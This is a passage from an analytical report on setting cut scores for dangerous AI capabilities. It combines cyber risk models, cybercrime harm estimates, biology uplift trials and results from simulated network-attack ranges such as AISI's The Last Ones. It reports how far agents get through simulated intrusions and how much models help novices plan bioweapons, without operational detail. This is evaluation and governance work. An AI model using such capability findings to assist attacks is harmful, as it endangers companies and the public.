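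The risk models divide attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker goals, such as gaining initial access to a network and moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Cybench results generally inform the estimates for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench results inform those for steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems.

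Because the calculation uses two scores, solving for a tolerated level of harm gives a boundary of score pairs rather than a single cut score. One pair might combine a high Cybench score with a low BountyBench score, and another the reverse. A developer that tracked only one test could miss a model crossing that boundary.

A cutoff based on one step would also be far too high if AI helped with the rest of the attack. SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies has ten factors. If an AI model raised each of them by 3.4%, total harm would increase by 40%. The malware step in the earlier example would rise from 25% to just under 26%, whereas the one-step calculation allowed 35%.

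### Human and simulated experts

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in the small-company ransomware scenario. Each had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and then revise them after a discussion. That was too much work to repeat for every scenario, so SaferAI simulated experts for the other eight by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

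SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human panel's estimated increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times as large, and the difference grew for harder benchmark tasks. The same tolerance would therefore produce a higher cut score with simulated experts than with human ones. SaferAI acknowledges that the simulated results may systematically underestimate the risk.

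The simulated experts sometimes also gave a lower estimate for a harder task, although SaferAI had told them that the AI model could do all the easier ones. The resulting curve can cross a tolerated level of harm more than once. SaferAI suggests that the simulated experts may have responded to how relevant a task seemed instead of how hard it was, or that their judgment of difficulty may have been more accurate than the official ranking.

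### Results of the cyber models

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased expected harm. An AI model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks increased it further. Attackers' skill had no clear relation to how much AI helped them. No single factor explained the increases, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

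Amateur phishing had the largest increase from the best existing models. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about targets. This seems plausible, but neither benchmark tests those skills, so the scores provide little evidence about this scenario. A cut score for it would need a test of persuasion or deception.

Expected harm fell in the espionage scenario and in the one with ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But SaferAI traces part of the decrease to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often much narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges they had been given. Narrower ranges can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities with no natural upper limit, SaferAI uses

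mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

where it chooses the lowest and highest values to fit the expert's range. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack has a best guess of $1 million and limits of zero and $10 million. The mean is $2.3 million. A simulated expert who keeps the same best guess but narrows the limits to $0.5 million and $3 million lowers the mean to $1.25 million. Expected harm falls by almost half, although the expert never claimed that the attack had become less damaging.

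The same skew affects the comparison with a hazard threshold. A few very high estimates raised the human panel's mean increase above the middle half of the distribution. An AI model's estimated harm could be below a tolerated level by the median and above it by the mean. If the threshold concerns expected harm, the mean is the right figure, but it depends heavily on the extreme values that experts find hardest to estimate.

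All nine risk models assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's abilities and that defenders don't respond. SaferAI presents the results as illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### A bioterrorism model based on a trial result

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, builds a simple risk model from historical cases, expert elicitation and comparisons with similar events. In this model, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone-wolf terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of STEM undergraduates who could synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also produced significant results in a study of attack operations.

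Righetti equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages. That implies $12 million per death and an average of 1.7 to 2 million deaths per epidemic, depending on whether the 10,000 deaths come from all such epidemics or only the additional ones. Scenarios in which AI could also help discover new viruses were worse. Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median ranges, but every forecast was highly uncertain.

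The risk model starts from a trial result instead of a benchmark score, so it avoids the difficult step of inferring laboratory performance from a written exam. An evaluator who has only a Virology Capabilities Test score would still have to make that inference before using the risk model. The trial result is also specific to the AI model tested and may soon be out of date.

In a simplified version of the inversion, suppose that the risk is proportional to the share of undergraduates who could make the pathogen. If raising that share by ten percentage points makes the risk six times as high, 2% of undergraduates can already do it. Someone who would tolerate a doubling of the risk could then accept a two-point rise. With 2% succeeding without AI, a trial would need roughly 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point rise, but about 1,100 for a two-point rise. The results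 also depend heavily on the baseline share, since a ten-point rise would multiply the risk by 21 if only 0.5% could make the pathogen now.

### A billion-dollar threshold for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues translated companies' cyber thresholds into expected annual harm so that they could compare them in a common unit. Their baseline of $500 billion comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who combined crime surveys with global spending on cybersecurity. The baseline's 90% interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but most cybercrime is not reported to the FBI, and the larger estimate also covers other countries and the cost of defence.

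For comparison, the paper uses $1 billion, a figure from California and New York laws on catastrophic risks from AI. The two are only loosely comparable because California's law concerns damage from a single incident, while the paper adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude reference and don't claim that an AI model above it has met the legal definition.

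They divided the $500 billion among ten pathways and chose the number of attempts, success rate and damage per success for each to match that total. They also chose how many attempts AI would add. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% success rate for the added attempts and $10,000 of damage per success. This gives $19.2 billion in added harm. The table groups their results for public access to an AI model at Mythos Preview's level.

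| Pathways | Harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, common malware, invoice fraud, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks on hardened targets, software suppliers, infrastructure and states | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The calculation uses only one measured AI capability, the completion rate on a simulated corporate network, which it takes as the success rate for attacks on large firms. Mythos Preview completed the network in six of ten attempts, so its rate is 60%. A model that never completes the network adds nothing on the two pathways for attacks on large firms but still adds $49.9 billion on the others. A model therefore exceeds $1 billion whatever its score, so the calculation can't place a cut score on the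 network test for that threshold.

The calculation gives a cut score only if society's limit on added harm is between $49.9 billion, the total at a completion rate of zero, and $79.9 billion, the total at 100%. At a limit of $60 billion, the cut score would be about one completion in three attempts, with GPT-5.5 (two in ten) below it and Mythos Preview above it. The common crimes would need their own indicator, because the paper's figures are for an advanced AI model and the calculation doesn't show how much less harm a weaker model would add.

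If we apply the $1 billion threshold only to the two large-firm pathways, the cut is a completion rate of 3.3%. Uncertainty in the baseline alone could move it anywhere from 1.7% to 17%. An AI model with a true completion rate of 3.3% would have a 71% chance of failing all ten attempts, so a result of zero out of ten would be weak evidence that a model was below the cut.

### How sensitive the total is

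Anterola and colleagues call their parameters illustrative, and some alternatives change the results a lot. They also estimated the success rate for attacks on large firms by multiplying the probabilities of the attack's phases, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. With the lower rate, those attacks would add $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion, and the total would still be about $52 billion.

The finding that public access adds more than $1 billion holds after this change and across the full range of baselines, which gives totals from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. The central estimate would fall to the threshold only if the assumed numbers of added attempts were all about 68 times too high. The added phishing attempts, for example, would have to be 0.3% of the existing number instead of 20%.

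The total could also be too low, because it applies the higher success rates only to the added attempts and leaves out help to existing attackers. If existing criminals used the AI model to reach the same rates on the six common-crime and large-firm pathways, the total would rise by $96.5 billion, more than the whole published estimate.

Defensive uses of AI are a more serious objection. Anterola and colleagues leave them out of the main estimate, then test what happens if defenders cancel some of the harm that AI adds through common crimes. Even if defenders cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain. But better scanning and patching would also stop attacks that happen without AI. If they reduced the existing $500 billion in harm by 14%, total harm wouldn't rise. The gross figure is still useful for comparing ways to release an AI model, since a company could give defenders access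 without giving it to everyone.

The paper estimates $0.32 billion in added harm under such restricted access, ranging from $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion across the baselines. The estimate depends on unsourced assumptions about how well identity checks and monitoring would keep criminals out. The authors calculate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the harm below $1 billion, and recommend this as a target for auditors to test.

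They also propose a trigger for stronger safeguards, based on completing the simulated network, but its justification doesn't depend on the dollar estimates.

### No number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too sparse to support a numerical estimate. Biological risk modellers lack the records of past attacks that cyber modellers have, so they can't observe how many attacks are attempted, how often they succeed or how much harm each success causes. Nor can they check experts' estimates of these quantities against outcomes.

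The available tests also cover only part of an attack. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning and obtaining materials to delivery and avoiding detection. The Virology Capabilities Test mainly covers the stage at which an attacker modifies a pathogen. Long-form questions about biological threats cover planning, but they are saturated. No test is at once unsaturated, validated by several organisations and relevant to all six stages. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest, but other groups can't replicate them.

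The paper specifies what a future threshold should look like but doesn't give a number. Experts would estimate the effect of AI on each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the simulation showed a large enough rise in the chance of a successful attack, such as a doubling, and if the rise came mainly from the stages that now stop most attackers. Nobody has yet collected these estimates.

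The restriction to those stages seems too strict. If every stage has to succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the stages' probabilities, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. Help with planning makes little difference if planning already succeeds 95% of the time. But if a novice's plan is sound only 10% of the time and AI raises this to 50%, the overall chance rises fivefold, even with no help in the laboratory. The absolute chance could still be tiny. Whether that is acceptable depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success, and the paper gives no values for either in biology.

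Righetti's estimate is for much the same kind of harm, so modellers can produce a number if they are willing to rely on judgment. The estimate can help a government decide whether the problem deserves attention, since even a tenth of 10,000 expected deaths a year would be serious. It is much weaker support for a rule that would stop a release when a trial shows an improvement of eight percentage points but not six.

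### What a model adds when its inputs are guesses

Multiplying uncertain estimates produces a result more uncertain than any of them. If experts know each of four inputs to within a factor of two either way, and their errors are independent, they know the product to within a factor of four. If all four estimates are too optimistic or all too pessimistic, the error could be a factor of 16. Breaking an attack into more steps helps only if experts know the parts much better than the whole. SaferAI recognises that this is a trade-off, and that an expert who judges a whole stage can draw on experience of routes that a detailed diagram leaves out.

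A risk model can still show which guesses matter. In the cybercrime calculation, phishing and other common crimes dominate the total, so a more precise completion rate would do little to settle whether public access adds $1 billion of harm. Estimates of how many attacks AI adds would be more useful. In SaferAI's ransomware model, experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, which benchmarks don't measure either. Without a model, evaluators might keep refining the capability test because it is the part they know how to improve.

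Modellers can also check numerical forecasts against events to some extent. SaferAI points out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and none appears, modellers have reason to revise it. This works for large effects, but the $67.9 billion in added cybercrime is only 14% of a baseline that researchers know to within a factor of ten. Ordinary changes in crime and reporting could easily hide a rise of that size. A wrong forecast might be easier to detect for narrower crimes with good records, such as ransomware against hospitals.

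SaferAI hopes that evaluators will be able to name a score above which they are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. This would be a rule-in score, and evaluators could define a rule-out score in the same way. With present inputs, the two scores would probably be far apart, and one or both might not exist on the chosen test. This would still be more informative than a single cut score, because developers would know which results can't support a conclusion.

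## Randomized trials of people with and without AI help

Surveys and risk models rely on estimates of how much a model with a given score would help a real person. A randomized trial measures this directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give only one group access to AI models, and set both the same task. The groups should be alike in other respects, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the AI. Because the models already have scores on proxy tests, each trial adds a point to the link curve.

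Even one point on the curve can help place a cut score. If the measured uplift is clearly below the hazard threshold, the cut score is above the tested models' scores, provided the curve only rises. If the uplift is clearly above the threshold, those models have already passed the cut score. But a small trial's results may be compatible with uplift on either side of the threshold.

### The Active Site trial

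The largest laboratory trial so far comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

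Seventy-six participants were randomly assigned to a group with internet access only. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

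The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the difference was not statistically significant.

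The other results were somewhat more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% with AI and 62.5% without). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Since Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, one significant result is fairly weak evidence.

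The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The models seem to have helped people get started. They were less helpful with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner, but were about as likely as people without it to ask for the right ones.

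After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so the many successes in cell culture also influence the estimates for tasks that few people completed. The estimate for DNA assembly will be too high if AI is good at explaining routine procedures but bad at choosing sequences.

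The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task doesn't apply to a whole project. If a project had six independent steps and AI made success at each one 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all six would rise 7.5-fold, assuming no step was already close to certain without AI. The main result's upper limit for the three core tasks together also happens to be 2.62.

### What the trial could have detected

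Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks were much harder than expected, and nine successes among 153 people are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, if 6.6% succeed without AI. A two-sided test can detect a difference in either direction. Active Site used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and requires fewer people.

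| Success rate with AI | Ratio to 6.6% | People per group, two-sided | People per group, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 1.5 | 1,090 | 860 |
| 13.2% | 2 | 320 | 250 |
| 19.8% | 3 | 100 | 80 |
| 33% | 5 | 35 | 27 |

The trial therefore had about a quarter of the people needed to detect a doubling with the usual two-sided test, and less than a third of those needed with the test it used. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate to about 12%, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They would have had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and would almost certainly have detected a fivefold rise.

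The observed counts give a 95% interval of roughly minus 10 to plus 7 percentage points for the change in the success rate, so a ten-point rise looks unlikely for these models and tasks. A reader could therefore conclude that mid-2025 models were below a hazard threshold of a ten-point rise on this workflow, but not that they were below a threshold of a doubling. Righetti's bioterrorism model also starts from a ten-point rise, though for making an actual pathogen.

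### The same models on written tests

OpenAI's o3, one of the models available from the start of the trial, had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), well above the 31% that OpenAI later used as an indicator of High capability. So a model can pass that cut score without giving novices a large advantage in the laboratory. The trial is evidence against using 31% as a rule-in score, but not evidence that 31% is too high for a rule-out score.

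The trial's point on the link curve is slightly imprecise because participants could choose among many models. Some hardly used the models, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models take in and produce). GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. How much participants used the models didn't predict their success at cell culture.

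*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study with models from the same period, found that novices could get a lot of help on written questions. This makes it less likely that novices had simply been bad at getting useful answers. The study recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on tasks from eight test suites, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

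On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, AI raised novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. Across all the tests, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

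The comparison with experts favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written test scores also come from just ten people without science backgrounds. Each alternated between working with and without AI, which controls for differences in ability but isn't the same as random assignment. Still, the effect on VCT was so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain it.

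Together, the two studies suggest that the main obstacle is applying AI's answers in the laboratory. Novices with AI could answer more VCT questions than experts could, but AI gave novices little measurable advantage in the laboratory, where they also had to diagnose problems themselves. People in both Active Site groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure shows things that are hard to put into words. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

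Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI on one virology design task, on which novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. They suspect that giving every participant the key scientific paper removed much of AI's advantage. The result is also harder to interpret because part of the instructions was mistakenly left out and the models refused some requests.

### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how many people in each group would complete the three core tasks.

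| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists were furthest off because they greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, with or without AI. However, their median forecasts imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to Hong and colleagues' later estimate for a typical task. The differences between forecaster groups were not statistically significant.

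Respondents to the earlier biorisk survey expected AI to match virologists on VCT years later than it did. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected AI to help more with laboratory work than it did. The panels were different, but together these errors suggest that experts thought the link curve was steeper than it is, meaning they expected higher scores to bring more practical benefit than they do.

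After seeing the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters re-estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only slightly overall, but among the 15 people whose forecasts about the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.7% if 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 25% with it, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with AI. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate therefore slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. Forecasters probably expected much of the risk to come from other sources, since their definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

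These answers can be used to express a hazard threshold for outbreaks as a trial result. Someone who would not accept a doubling of the outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.6%, could interpolate between the forecasts and get a threshold of about 20% success with AI. Active Site's AI group was below this threshold, with a success rate of 5.2% and a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. A new trial of the same size as the original, about 75 people per group, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20%.

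The forecasters' median predictions for the AI group were 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If they are right, models won't reach this threshold before 2030. But the threshold depends on their judgment about outbreaks, which the trial didn't test. Their risk estimates, like other conditional forecasts, may also reflect other kinds of progress.

### Anthropic's fivefold cut-off

Anthropic has run trials that tested planning rather than laboratory work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no human uplift trials for the six other developers it assessed.

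Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, below its fivefold cut-off for significant additional risk. As Ho and Berg point out, however, the control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. If the maximum score is 100%, the greatest possible uplift is fourfold, so even a model that helped everyone write a perfect plan would fall below the cut-off.

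Ho and Berg acknowledge that scores might be able to exceed 100%, which would remove the contradiction, but they found that Anthropic's system card for the model didn't specify the range. The card also mentioned a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which they think may be the increase divided by the score with AI. That formula gives exactly 0.8 for a fivefold uplift, so the two figures would be the same cut-off in different forms. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published three months after this objection, describes the trials but doesn't discuss the cut-off.

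A ratio of success rates has a low ceiling whenever the control group does fairly well. In the Active Site trial, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect help couldn't have made people more than 1.8 times as likely to succeed. A ratio of odds has no such ceiling. If Anthropic's scores do stop at 100%, a rise from 25% to 63% is 2.53-fold as a ratio of scores but about fivefold as a ratio of odds. A developer could reach opposite conclusions from the same result depending on the measure, so it needs to justify the measure as well as the cut-off.

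It is also unclear how a better plan affects the chance of a successful attack. For example, if a plan has six essential steps, each with the same independent chance of being right, and the score is the proportion it gets right, then a score of 25% means a 0.02% chance that the whole plan is right. A score of 63% means a 6% chance, more than 250 times as high. In reality, one remaining mistake might also make every plan useless. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that it wasn't sure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates depended on a probabilistic model.

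Anthropic also counted critical failures, the mistakes most likely to ruin a plan. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, made substantially fewer of them. This count may be a better measure of danger than the average score, because extra marks for easy parts of a plan can't make up for a fatal mistake.

Another of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 treated the model alone as a stand-in for a novice with AI help. The cut-off was to match or exceed experts on at least 27 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this stand-in would usually make the uplift look too large, since models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI 25%. An exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions,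 on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone 21%.

### Other trials

OpenAI ran a planning trial with GPT-4 in 2024, involving 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither increase was statistically significant. Anthropic's effect with Opus 4 was larger, which may mean that models had improved, but the tasks and grading also differed, so the two results can't simply go on the same link curve.

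Two laboratory pilots were too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift on basic procedures. Participants with only internet access did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI reasoning model with the internet alone at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with no more than ten participants.

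As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. Alongside Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a planning trial in which biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The trial is more relevant to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons than to its threshold for helping people with basic training.

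### From single trials to a curve

A new trial for every model would be slow and expensive. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores. They define uplift *U* as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and suggest a regression of the form

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where each B is a model's score on a different benchmark and each β is the weight that best fits the trial results. This is a link curve with several scores instead of one. A developer could use it to estimate a new model's uplift and run a human trial only when the estimate exceeded a set level.

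There are far too few comparable trials to fit the regression now. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, which would make it hard to estimate each benchmark's weight separately. A new model may score higher than any model in a past trial, so the regression would have to extrapolate just when a developer most needed an accurate answer. Saturated benchmarks would add little information.

Even the slope between two points would be uncertain. If Active Site repeated its trial with newer models and again had so few successes, it could estimate the change in uplift only to within about a factor of six either way. A better design might randomly assign people to no AI, an older model or a newer one in the same trial. Easier tasks would produce more successes, but if too many people succeeded without AI, there would again be little room for improvement.

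Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to put more weight on avoiding missed dangers than behavioural science studies usually do. They recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. At Active Site's baseline, detecting a fivefold uplift with that probability would take about 56 people per group, fewer than the trial had. Detecting a doubling would take about 530 per group. They also recommend testing whether an effect is below a stated limit before claiming safety, since a non-significant result can mean that the trial was too small.

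### Stand-in tasks, motivated groups and old models

A laboratory trial is still a proxy test, because researchers can't ask people to make a weapon. Active Site supplied the materials and equipment, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It also tested the tasks separately and simplified some of them, especially DNA assembly. These choices could make success look easier than it would be in practice. They also meant the trial couldn't measure any help AI gives with acquiring supplies or coordinating the work.

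Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking a stand-in task by testing whether it predicts performance on similar safe tasks. In their example, performance on the stand-in would have to explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on those tasks. This standard is quite low, since it could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. A stand-in could also meet it on safe tasks and still predict performance on dangerous ones poorly.

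The participants also differ from serious attackers. Active Site paid people by the hour, didn't let them study outside the sessions, and ended the trial after eight weeks. A determined group could work for months, choose its most capable member, and learn to use AI much better than someone with four hours of training. Even at the internet group's success rate, there would be about an even chance that at least one of ten people completed all three core tasks. A trial of individual novices can't show how much AI would help a group that divides the work or includes a trained biologist.

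Publication also takes time. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, the month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The results can still support an inability claim for a later model that scores no higher than the tested ones on relevant proxies, but a developer's newest model usually scores higher. Ho and Berg suggest that developers could run laboratory studies at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every release. Even then, if publication took as long as it did for Active Site's trial, developers would often rely on results from models at least six months old.

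## Simulated network attacks and real intrusions

Evaluators can test models on cyberattacks much faster than on laboratory work, because an AI agent can attempt a whole attack by itself on a simulated network. A test takes hours or days and needs no volunteers. However, it doesn't establish what the same agent could do to a real company, and the only direct evidence of that comes from actual intrusions.

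### From single challenges to whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI began building cyber ranges because these challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and hardly represented the monitoring on a defended network.

Single challenges also don't show whether a model can sustain a long operation. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate risk, but they seem more likely to overestimate it, because a test that hides these failures would make a model look more capable of a full attack than it is.

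Saturation was another reason for the change. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In a study by the research organisation RAND, people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking.

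AISI's range "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that Anterola and colleagues used in their estimate of cybercrime, has about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to reach a protected database and take its data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's results, describes nine milestones along the attack's 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

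### Results on The Last Ones

The table combines AISI's published results with those collected by Anterola and colleagues. Runs could use up to 100 million tokens unless stated otherwise. Mythos Preview appears twice because AISI tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training).

| Model | Released | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 (10 million tokens) |
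| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 (only 5 runs went past 10 million tokens) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 (only 5 runs went past 10 million tokens) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Tested by May 2026 | Shown only on a chart | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 or 3 of 10 |

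By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

The two counts for Mythos Preview are both correct because they describe different checkpoints. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The counts alone are weak evidence of this. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had nine completions in total, their counts would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it.

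It is less clear why the two GPT-5.5 counts differ. Anterola and colleagues took their count of two completions in ten runs from OpenAI's system card, while AISI reported three in ten in its May post and didn't explain the difference. AISI may have repeated the test or scored one run differently. Ten runs are too few to distinguish the two rates. The exact 95% interval for the true completion rate is about 3% to 56% after two successes and 7% to 65% after three.

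Even a perfectly measured completion rate would apply only to easy targets. The Last Ones has no active defenders and little defensive software, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alerts. Its designers also planted the weaknesses that make the attack possible. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the result didn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

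### Average steps and full completions

Evaluators could place a cut score on either the average number of steps or the completion rate, and the choice can change which models reach it. In Anterola and colleagues' table, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both average 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 completes the range in 20% of runs and Mythos Preview in 60%. The two models would therefore fall on the same side of any cut on average steps, but only Mythos Preview would reach a cut at a 50% completion rate.

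This example is probably less striking than it looks, because the average of 22 steps seems to come from the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and the 60% completion rate from the newer one. If the same ten runs had produced both figures, the six complete runs would account for 192 of the 220 steps, and the four failures would have averaged only seven steps each, which is worse than an average run by Opus 4.5. With three completions, the seven failures would have averaged about 18 steps, which is much more plausible.

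A model that averages 22 of 32 steps over ten runs could have completed the range as many as six times, or never, if every run stalled at step 22. Completion rates are also very sensitive to reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 95.1% to 98.4% would triple the completion rate, from 20% to 60%.

The better measure depends on the harm. If an attacker does damage only by reaching the database, completions are closer to the real effect. But an attacker who gets halfway through a company's network might still find something to steal or ransom. The step count partly reflects that, though it weights every step equally.

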